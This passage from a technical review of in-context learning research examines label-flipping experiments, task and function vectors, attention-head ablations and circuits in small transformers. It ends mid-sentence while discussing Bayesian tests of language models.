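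Random labels lowered the log likelihood in almost every case where a model could do the task. For the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the log likelihood fell on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 (detecting paraphrases) and 0.80 (sorting news by topic). If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 0.80 means the typical probability of the correct label fell by more than half. Random labels did more harm with more demonstrations and in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used a fixed 16 demonstrations, and GPT-3 was their only model with more than 20 billion parameters.

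I think this settles the narrow question. Kossen and colleagues drew their random labels from the task's own training set, so the inputs and the mix of labels stayed the same on average and only the pairing between them changed. A model that could only recognize tasks would have given the same probabilities with the random labels as with the correct ones.

### Arbitrary labels, model size and the number of demonstrations

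Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary symbols to measure task learning. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 (from 350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion and OPT models of 350 million to 66 billion on 16 classification datasets. The symbols were digits, letters or punctuation marks. Even these can have associations from pretraining, such as "0" with negative, so they reassigned the symbols to the classes for each prompt.

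With random labels, accuracy was well above chance but didn't improve much with larger models or more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they received, while large ones improved steadily as demonstrations were added. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct natural labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but didn't reach its accuracy with correct natural labels. Improvement was slower on natural language inference, which requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment tasks.

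The flat curve probably understates recognition in large models. Random labels remove information, but they also present a false mapping, and a model that is good at learning from pairs will learn some of it. Larger models may therefore recognize tasks better but also lose more accuracy from the false labels, and these effects could cancel out. The conditions are also not fully comparable, because the prompts with symbols left out natural-language wording that the other prompts contained. The rise with symbols is harder to explain away, since only the pairs in those prompts give the answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance.

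*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports a similar pattern with the labels "foo" and "bar". The experiments tested OpenAI models and Google's PaLM models on seven tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when these words replaced natural labels. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the model with 540 billion scored well above it.

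Learning which of two labels goes with which class takes only one bit of information. With six classes and six labels, there are 720 possible assignments, so learning the right one takes about 9.5 bits. In both cases, the model may just be attaching new names to classes it already distinguishes.

Kossen and colleagues devised a task that rules this out more convincingly. They had models identify the writer of each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. The messages had never been public, so no model could have stored which style belonged to whom. LLaMA-2 models learned the task from demonstrations, and larger models did better. Of all the models tested, only one small Falcon model failed to beat chance. The 2023 experiments with PaLM and OpenAI models included another task of this type, in which the inputs are lists of numbers and an arbitrary linear boundary separates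 the classes. Large enough models could do that too. Retrieval from a list of complete input-label mappings can't explain either result, though the models may have used general knowledge about how writing styles differ in the message task.

### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to override the answer it would otherwise give. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, the researchers flipped a growing share of the labels and scored the answers against the true labels. With every label flipped, a model that always followed the demonstrations would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the demonstrations more than three-quarters of the time, and accuracy for the PaLM models without instruction tuning fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and small models barely changed their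 answers.

The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. Their evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker than it looks, because they counted every GPT-3 model as small based on its behavior, although the largest has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models that did better. The PaLM comparison is sounder because those models were trained on the same data and differed only in size.

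Kossen and colleagues also found that smaller models follow flipped labels to some extent. But even in large models, predictions under flipped labels remained less certain than under normal ones, and the gap stopped closing as the context filled up. Predictions under arbitrary labels such as A and B fell in between, as we would expect if the models had no strong preference about those labels. They concluded that demonstrations can't remove the effect of preferences from pretraining. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped didn't remove it either.

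A later study of small models seems at first to show something stronger. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Flipping changes every label, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model whatsoever. The accuracies in the paper's appendix are much more informative. These are for film-review sentences from the dataset SST-2, scored against the true labels:

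| Model | 1 flipped demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the base Llama model followed the flipped rule in 62.6% of its answers. Its accuracy with eight correct demonstrations was 91.9%, so its lower accuracy with flipped labels is not a general failure at the task. Accuracy was still dropping at eight demonstrations for all five models, and the PaLM experiments used four times as many on two-class tasks. The prompts also told the models to classify the sentiment of the review, which contradicts the flipped demonstrations. Small models in this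 study therefore flip their labels partially and unevenly, and the data don't support the paper's claim that they cannot flip them.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also provides evidence against a simple size threshold. On tasks that depend on understanding a passage, even models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped mappings. Some of these were state-space models, which use a running state instead of attention, though models with attention gained the most from further demonstrations. Size helps, but the training data and the task also matter, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can do what some much larger models from 2020 could not.

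### How further training changes the balance

Further training on prompts with demonstrations can make a model either less or more attentive to labels. Min and colleagues tested one such model, MetaICL, which had been trained further on a large collection of tasks in few-shot form to improve its in-context learning. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, a smaller drop than in the other models. The researchers suspect that the extra training taught it to rely on simpler features of a prompt, such as its format.

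After instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters scored 9.6 points higher when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance with flipped labels, so this training made the usual meanings of labels harder to override.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, then trained the instruction-tuned models further on 22 datasets whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000. They tested the models on 11 other tasks, with new symbols. When the prompts contained neither instructions nor meaningful labels, average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 60.3% for the 62-billion-parameter model and from 58.1% to 63.6% for the 540-billion-parameter model. Guessing would have scored 42.4%. The smallest model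 also improved on such prompts but lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with meaningful labels.

Symbol tuning also improved performance with flipped labels by 26.5 to 34 points, although the training contained no flipped labels. The models still did no better than guessing on average, so they had mostly stopped following the usual meanings but did not reliably follow the reversed ones. Symbol tuning helped with tasks other than classification too. On problems such as removing the last element of a list, the smallest model gained 18.2 points and the largest gained 3.6.

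The training loss can explain the difference between MetaICL and symbol tuning. If the labels are ordinary words, a model can usually predict the next label from the review alone, so attending to the earlier pairs lowers the loss only slightly. Attending to them lowers the loss much more when the labels are arbitrary. In Bayesian terms, symbol tuning gives more prior probability to tasks with unfamiliar mappings. But it could equally have improved an internal learning algorithm, and the accuracies are consistent with both descriptions.

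### Tests on newer models

All the results from before 2025 come from models now several generations old, and more recent experiments mostly use small open models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six such models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. In a task with four animal labels, three of them scored 78–92% with balanced, correct labels and 45–73% with random ones. Their accuracy fell by more than the average that Min and colleagues reported but stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing, so newer models can still recognize a task without correct pairings.

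Liu also gave all eight demonstrations the same label. When that label was "cat", Qwen3-8B never chose "dog" for descriptions of dogs. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, its accuracy was 42%. In another condition, the labels were nonsense words from a list of five. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this is inconsistent with Bayesian accounts such as that of Xie and colleagues, because nonsense labels match no coherent concept and the models should go back to the sensible answer.

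That objection holds only for a prior that excludes prompts with made-up labels. A reader who has seen eight lines ending in nonsense words will expect the ninth to end in one too, whatever the line describes. The jump from 0% to 42% also has a simple Bayesian explanation, since a single "dog" label is strong evidence against the rule that the answer is always "cat". Liu's finding about order is harder to explain in Bayesian terms. One corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed just before the query but had no effect at the start of the prompt. A Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as exchangeable would have responded equally in both cases.

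In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical conflict. Social scientists use language models to sort texts by written definitions, such as those for types of political violence. The researchers used the labelled examples most similar to each text as demonstrations, then changed the examples' labels but not the definitions. On reports of violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B's score against the original labels fell from 0.81 to 0.43 out of 1. In a separate test without demonstrations, the researchers moved the definitions to different labels, and the models rarely followed them. On news reports of protests, the smaller Mistral-7B followed the moved definition in 11% of cases and kept the label's original meaning in 56%. So demonstrations can override a label's usual meaning more effectively than a definition can.

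Models that process images or sound show similar conflicts. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that, after seeing up to 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models gave much more probability to the correct answer about images that contradict their expectations, while their answers about real images hardly changed. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels made audio models noticeably worse at recognizing speech but had little effect on how well they recognized emotions, and left the format of their answers intact.

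None of these studies tested the leading closed models of 2026. The trend with size suggests that these models would follow new mappings more readily, but they have also had much more instruction tuning, which had the opposite effect in PaLM, so the 2023 figures may not apply to them.

### What the answers imply about the mechanism

A toy calculation shows why we can't infer retrieval from insensitivity to labels, or optimization from following flipped labels.

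Suppose that a model gives a review the score w × s, where s is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Pretraining has left it with w = 1. The demonstrations' labels become targets y, with 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The model takes one gradient step on half the summed squared error, with learning rate 0.02. After n demonstrations,

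w = 1 − 0.02 × n × (1 − m)

where m is the average of s × y. This average is 1 for correct labels, 0 when half the labels are wrong and −1 when all are flipped.

For comparison, a Bayesian predictor could have only two hypotheses, the usual rule and the flipped one, with starting odds of 25,000 to 1 in favour of the usual rule. If each label is assumed to have a 60% chance of following the true rule, each demonstration changes the odds by a factor of 1.5.

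| Demonstrations | Gradient step: w | Bayesian: odds for the usual rule | Both answer, for a favourable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, half of them wrong | 0.68 | 25,000 to 1 | positive |
| 16, all flipped | 0.36 | 38 to 1 | positive |
| 32, half of them wrong | 0.36 | 25,000 to 1 | positive |
| 32, all flipped | −0.28 | 1 to 17 | negative |

Random labels and a moderate number of flipped labels don't change either predictor's answers, but a larger number of flipped labels does. The optimizer is insensitive to random labels because it starts from a good guess and the wrong labels largely cancel the right ones. So although we would expect retrieval to produce this insensitivity, the insensitivity doesn't prove that a model is using retrieval. Similarly, a model that follows flipped labels need not be reducing a loss, because a Bayesian predictor will also follow them if its prior gives the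 flipped rule any probability. Pretraining on a huge variety of text could plausibly produce such a broad prior, as high task diversity did in the regression experiments.

The fall in confidence that Kossen and colleagues measured doesn't distinguish the gradient step from Bayesian inference either. With random labels, the gradient step becomes less confident and this particular Bayesian learner does not, but a Bayesian learner that also had to infer how noisy the labels are would become less confident too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes flipped-label behaviour with a model of belief updating. Its predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.96 with a language model's behaviour on financial news as the researchers varied the number of demonstrations and pushed the language model's activations towards one set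 of labels or the other. This shows that belief updating describes the behaviour well, but it doesn't rule out other good descriptions.

Real models differ from both toy predictors in two ways. As flipped labels accumulated, the Bayesian would become certain of the flipped rule, and an optimizer that kept reducing its loss would approach w = −1. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested stopped improving partway. Both toy predictors would also ignore the order of the demonstrations. But when Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round, the models' predictions favoured whichever rule came last, even though both kinds of prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped labels.

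Either account can fit these results with an extra assumption. A Bayesian learner that expects the labels to return to their usual meaning at some point would never become fully certain of the flipped rule, and would give more weight to recent evidence. An optimizer could give older demonstrations less weight in its loss, as the MesaNet layer does. Both assumptions are plausible, but they make the accounts harder to test with labels alone.

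A third kind of mechanism finds the demonstrations most similar to the query and copies their label. It needs neither a prior over tasks nor a loss. Mishra and colleagues tried this with a program that chose the most common label among the selected examples, without using a language model to classify the text. On two of their three datasets, it achieved 74–93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from the same demonstrations. Flipping the labels of those examples would flip the program's answers. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup, and a transformer could do it without comparing candidate rules.

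Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their distinction. A model that learns a mapping to new symbols might be running gradient descent, or it might be relating the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The label experiments show that large language models use the pairing of inputs and labels, and that they can acquire some mappings they could not have stored. To find out how, researchers have to look beyond the output labels, for example at the attention heads that *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) associates with each ability.

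## Task vectors, attention heads and circuits inside the network

Researchers have also intervened on a model's activations, because labels alone don't settle how it uses its demonstrations. The main technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on another prompt and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the second answer changes as expected from the first prompt, the later layers must be using information in the saved activation. This is stronger evidence than the probes used to search for gradient descent could give.

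### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used patching to ask whether a language model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector. Their prompts look like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the early layers turn the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S) at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query x:

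answer = f(x; θ(S))

An ordinary forward pass doesn't enforce this division. The early layers can mix the query into θ, and the later layers can attend to the demonstrations directly. Hendel and colleagues prevented both. They extracted θ from a prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum", so that it could contain nothing about corn. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the activation at the arrow with θ in one middle layer, chosen on separate data.

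"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, translating a word or finding the next letter. When given the task vector but no demonstrations, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. Without the vector or demonstrations, accuracy was only 10–20%. The vector also outweighed the prompt when the two conflicted. In one test, the demonstrations asked for the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts asking for the first. LLaMA gave the first item 78% of the time.

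Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads:

1. They ran the model on many ten-demonstration prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last position.
2. They shuffled the labels in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer showed the task.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
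4. They repeated this for every head and task, and kept the heads with the largest average effect.

Todd and colleagues selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs. The researchers added this vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
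|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages over six tasks count only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector recovers rather than overall accuracy. The vector probably works better with shuffled labels because those prompts still show the format and the kind of answer to give.

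The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x. With the antonym vector added, it did so 68% of the time.

### Three readings of a task vector

These results look like task retrieval. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't hold a dictionary of antonyms or a list of capitals, so that knowledge must be in the weights, and the vector only selects it. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to the references that programs use to call a function stored elsewhere. They found that inserting the vectors in late layers had little effect, which suggests that a vector triggers computation in later layers rather than writing the answer directly.

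However, the choice of tasks favours this reading. Nobody could work out the capital of Egypt from the capitals of ten other countries, so on any account of in-context learning, the model must use stored knowledge here. Success on such tasks doesn't show what happens when a mapping is new to the model.

Fitting, like retrieval, can produce a compact task vector. In the earlier example with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the memorizing predictor takes a slope of about 1 from its list, and ridge regression computes a slope of 10/6. Each slope is a one-number task vector. Patched into a run that contains only x = 3, the first would give about 3 and the second 5, but we couldn't tell from a successful patch whether the slope had been looked up or computed. Hendel and colleagues call the part of the model that produces the task vector θ a "learning algorithm", but their definition covers any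 function from demonstrations to vectors, including a lookup.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the task vector acts as one extra demonstration, a weighted combination of the real ones. Dong and colleagues studied linear-attention transformers trained on regression prompts with a blank token, instead of the arrow, between each input and output. At certain critical points of the training loss, the first layer joins each input to its output and writes mixtures of the demonstrations onto the blank tokens. The other layers then run GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had found in their deeper models. On this reading, the task vector is part of an optimizer's training data rather than its solution. These small models didn't need the task vector, since they predicted equally well when trained without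 blank tokens. Dong and colleagues suggest that it serves as a backup when some of the context gets lost.

### Tasks that one vector does not carry

The extra-demonstration account makes a prediction that researchers can test. One gradient step from zero on a single demonstration (a, b) gives a prediction proportional to

b (a · x)

The dot product is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of b. Suppose a task has to turn x into y and y back into x. Then x and y must both be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the same rule to y gives c²x, which has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1. One demonstration can therefore support copying (y = x) or reversal (y = −x), but no other two-way task.

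Dong and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on such tasks with ten demonstrations. In one prompt, lower-case letters become capitals and capitals become lower-case.

| Task | One direction: demonstrations / vector | Both directions mixed: demonstrations / vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case to capital letters | 100% / 91% | 100% / 55% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 76% / 51% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 70% / 47% |
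| Antonyms | – | 83% / 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | 100% / 98% |

The exceptions fit the prediction as well as the failures do if words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite vectors. But the failures may have a simpler cause. The vector usually comes from a prompt with a dummy query. If the final position already encodes "make it a capital" because the dummy query was in lower case, the vector will be wrong for about half of the real queries. The derivation is also for linear attention, while language models have many nonlinear layers after the point where the vector is inserted. The vector also doesn't behave like an ordinary single demonstration. In LLaMA-13B, a vector made from ten demonstrations gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks such as plurals and past tenses, while one real demonstration gave 56%.

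Rules that no single demonstration can define are a harder test of task vectors. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, had LLaMA-7B answer 1 for strings of six or more characters and 0 for shorter ones. One demonstration was enough for 70% accuracy at naming capitals, but the model needed more than seven to pass 80% on string length. When the researchers patched in a single vector from the final position, accuracy on string length stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. That vector does not meet the standard proposed in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as formed only if it comes close to few-shot performance and beats the model without demonstrations.

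The researchers then patched the activations at the answer position of every demonstration, into a prompt with other strings and random answers. These "rule vectors" worked better:

| Task | Normal demonstrations | Single vector, averaged over prompts | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of strings of a's and b's | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| Length of strings of mixed letters | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Whether a digit is at least 5 | 64% | 62% | 60% |
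| Whether y ≥ x for a point, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 56% | 61% |

The rule vectors recovered only 50–60% of the improvement over guessing on the string and point tasks, so much of the mechanism is outside these vectors. They did slightly worse than the averaged single vector on the digit task, although the paper reports that they did better on every task. All of these results come from one early model.

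The absence of a single task vector isn't evidence against optimization. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the attention layer sums a contribution from each demonstration without computing the slope, so the final position holds no query-independent summary to extract. This matches what Zheng and colleagues found, but a mechanism that copies the labels of similar demonstrations would leave the same pattern.

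Two of their other results are relevant to this choice. When they read an answer out of each layer, accuracy jumped in the same middle layers whether the prompt contained few demonstrations or many. If the model were improving its estimate layer by layer, accuracy would probably rise gradually, though this method can miss progress stored in another form. They also removed from the rule vectors the directions that encode string length. This barely reduced accuracy in the middle layers, where patching worked best, so at that depth the model isn't simply comparing the query's length with the lengths in the demonstrations.

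Newer models show a similar split between tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, and the improvement roughly tracked few-shot accuracy. On the other two, which involve counting the colours or fruits in a short list, a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. Usable vectors formed only at certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. A linear probe could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt, including at tokens where patching achieved little, which is a further reason not to infer a mechanism from probes alone.

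### How much the effect of demonstrations depends on the query

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer vectors with and without 30 demonstrations on eight classification datasets. They then tried several ways to reproduce the difference for new queries. One method added the same vector to every query, the average difference over 256 unlabelled queries. Another used a linear map, fitted by ridge regression, to calculate a separate correction from each query's own vector.

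| What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query only | 63.48% |
| Query and a constant vector | 55.72% |
| Query and a linear map's correction | 75.21% |
| Query and a two-layer network's correction | 77.74% |
| Query and 30 demonstrations | 82.66% |

Adding the constant gave worse results than adding nothing, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the correction has to depend on the query. That is right for the final layer, where only the read-out remains. A constant added there changes a given label's score by the same amount for every query, so it can make "positive" more likely in general but can't help decide which reviews are positive. Demonstrations must therefore do more than shift the model's preference among labels.

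The result doesn't refute the vectors of Hendel and colleagues, which are also the same for every query but enter at a middle layer, so the remaining layers can combine them with the query. These vectors reached 70.75% on the same datasets, but this was only 38% of the improvement from the demonstrations, much weaker than their result on the simple tasks of 2023. The researchers fitted the linear map from outside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model contains such a map.

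In a smaller experiment in the same paper, more relevant to learning, Kwon and colleagues gave the model 30 noise-free examples of a linear function of six inputs, written as text. Least squares would solve this problem exactly, and always answering 0 would give an expected squared error of 6. The model's error was 3.97 with the demonstrations in its prompt, 5.97 with a task vector extracted by Hendel and colleagues' method, and 5.23 with a function vector. So on a task with no stored answer to select, a single vector carried little or no information about the function, and even the full prompt left the model far from least squares. The vectors may have done poorly partly because a numerical answer takes several tokens.

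### Removing attention heads

Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change an answer, and removing the component tests whether the model needs it. Earlier studies had mostly credited in-context learning to induction heads, which copy what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these with the heads that contribute to function vectors, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

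They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much the head attended, during the repetition, to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score was Todd and colleagues' measure of how much a head restores the correct answer when the labels are shuffled. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

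The correlation matters because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that help form function vectors. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but kept any induction heads that ranked in the top 2% for function vectors, and any function-vector heads that ranked in the top 2% for induction. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, which deletes the information specific to the current prompt.

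They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Without the control, removing induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy, and removing function-vector heads lowered it more. With the control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

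The results were different for token loss, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as the models grew. Earlier studies often used this measure and small models, which explains much of the disagreement. A model can evidently use one mechanism to improve its predictions over a long text and another to perform a demonstrated task, so evidence about token loss doesn't automatically apply to few-shot prompts.

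The result for function-vector heads is partly circular. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their ability to restore correct answers in few-shot prompts, so we would expect removing them to lower few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The finding that larger models keep most of their few-shot accuracy without the other induction heads is more informative, because the selection method did not guarantee it. It is evidence against the idea that few-shot performance in these models is mainly literal copying.

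Induction heads may still be a necessary stage of training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them started out as induction heads, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn function-vector heads. Researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

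These findings don't identify the algorithm that the function-vector heads take part in. Todd and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. The heads would do this whether they were gathering information about which stored task to use or summing the demonstrations' contributions to a gradient step.

Comparing demonstrations with instructions slightly complicates the retrieval account. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or demonstrations from below 20% to above 50%. If each stored task had a single internal representation that triggered it, instructions and demonstrations should both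 activate it through mostly the same attention heads. But of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. The retrieval account could still be right if several different representations can trigger the same task.

### Two circuits in a small transformer

Researchers can trace the whole computation in a small enough model. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), with two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. Each layer had one attention block and one feed-forward network. They cut one connection at a time, by replacing the vector that passed along it with an average, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found two main circuits, which both begin with an attention layer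 that copies the previous state into each position, so that every position holds a pair of neighbouring states.

**The pooling circuit** identifies a known chain and uses its stored transition probabilities. The first feed-forward network converts each pair into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second feed-forward network combines φ with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state. The code φ is a task vector. When the researchers patched φ from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted according to the first chain's transitions.

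Averaging suits this purpose because the log-probability of a sequence under a chain is a sum over the sequence's pairs. An average can therefore contain everything needed to compare the stored chains except the sequence's length. Linear decoding results suggested that φ encodes the posterior over the stored chains, not the transition frequencies.

In **the induction circuit**, the second attention layer finds the earlier positions that come immediately after an occurrence of the current state, and averages the states at those positions. This gives the fraction of times each state has followed the current one so far, without the circuit storing any chains.

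As a toy example, suppose the weights store two chains with two states each, one that switches state 90% of the time and one that switches 10% of the time, and the context is A B B A B A B B A B. It contains seven switches and two repeats, which favour the first chain by 9⁵ (about 59,000) to 1. The pooling circuit therefore gives A a probability of about 0.9 as the next state. The induction circuit finds five earlier B's, three followed by A and two by B, and gives A a probability of 0.6. If the context came from one of the stored chains, the pooling circuit's answer is better, and it needs less context to reach that answer than the induction circuit does. If the context came from a new chain, the pooling circuit can't represent the right answer, but the induction circuit will approach it as the context grows.

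### How the number of chains selects a circuit

The number of training chains determines which circuit the network ends up with. Early in training, the network ignores order and predicts from the overall frequency of each state. An induction circuit and a memorizing circuit then both start to develop. The induction circuit takes about as long to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit first predicts better gains more influence over the output and so receives more of the gradient, and the other stops developing.

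This race produces a threshold at about 94 chains. Below it the network memorizes, and above it the induction circuit forms first. With exactly 94 chains, the induction circuit formed early in some of 64 training runs and never formed in the rest, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways, and the threshold rose both times, as expected from a race. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the architecture, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain.

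The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, the induction circuit forms first, but the pooling circuit eventually replaces it because it has a lower training loss. Other researchers observed the same transient generalization in regression. The switch comes later as the number of chains grows, and the researchers estimated the threshold by extrapolating these delays to the point where the switch would never happen. Counting how many chains the network had memorized gave a somewhat lower estimate, about 5,000. The bottleneck appears to be in decoding, since removing one layer from the network that decodes φ in a simplified version of the pooling circuit lowered the threshold tenfold.

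### Counting, scoring and search

The induction circuit learns transition probabilities that it has never seen. In the toy example, if p is the probability that A follows B, the log loss on the five observed transitions is −3 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p). An optimizer that adjusted p step by step to reduce this loss would end at the minimum, p = 3/5. The circuit reaches the same value with one matching operation and one average. It has no evident representation of the loss, holds no candidate values of p and does not improve an estimate over repeated steps. It is not a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, so a transformer can learn a new task in context without being one.

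The pooling circuit is closer to that definition, even though it only retrieves. It has a fixed set of options, the stored chains, and φ carries information about how well each one fits the context. But the circuit evaluates all the chains in a single average, weighting each one's predictions by its probability, rather than picking the chain that scores highest. Whether this counts as search depends on how loosely we define the word.

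The pooling circuit, a pooled code followed by a decoder, can retrieve a stored task or estimate a new one, depending on the training data. In the stripped-down version, Gibson and colleagues gave φ at least 100 dimensions, enough for a full table of transitions between ten states. When they trained the network on a very large number of chains, the decoder read the transition probabilities out of φ and predicted new chains about as well as counting does. When they trained it on few chains, the network recognized stored ones instead, even when φ was large enough for the whole table. A task vector that works when patched into a language model could therefore reflect either process, and tests on familiar tasks such as capitals and antonyms can't distinguish the two.

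## Tests of pretrained language models against Bayes' rule and gradient descent

Tracing a whole circuit is much harder in a model with billions of parameters than in a two-layer transformer. Researchers can instead work out a property that every Bayesian predictor of a certain kind, or every model that runs gradient descent on its demonstrations, must have, and test whether language models have it. A failed test can rule out a hypothesis even if nobody knows the model's prior or has found the circuit.

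### Predictions that should not drift

Suppose that a Bayesian predictor starts with no idea of a coin's bias and has seen two heads and one tail. By the formula (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), it gives heads a probability of 3/5. Now let it imagine the next toss, by sampling from its own prediction. An imagined head would raise the probability of heads to 4/6, and an imagined tail would lower it to 3/6. On average, the new prediction is

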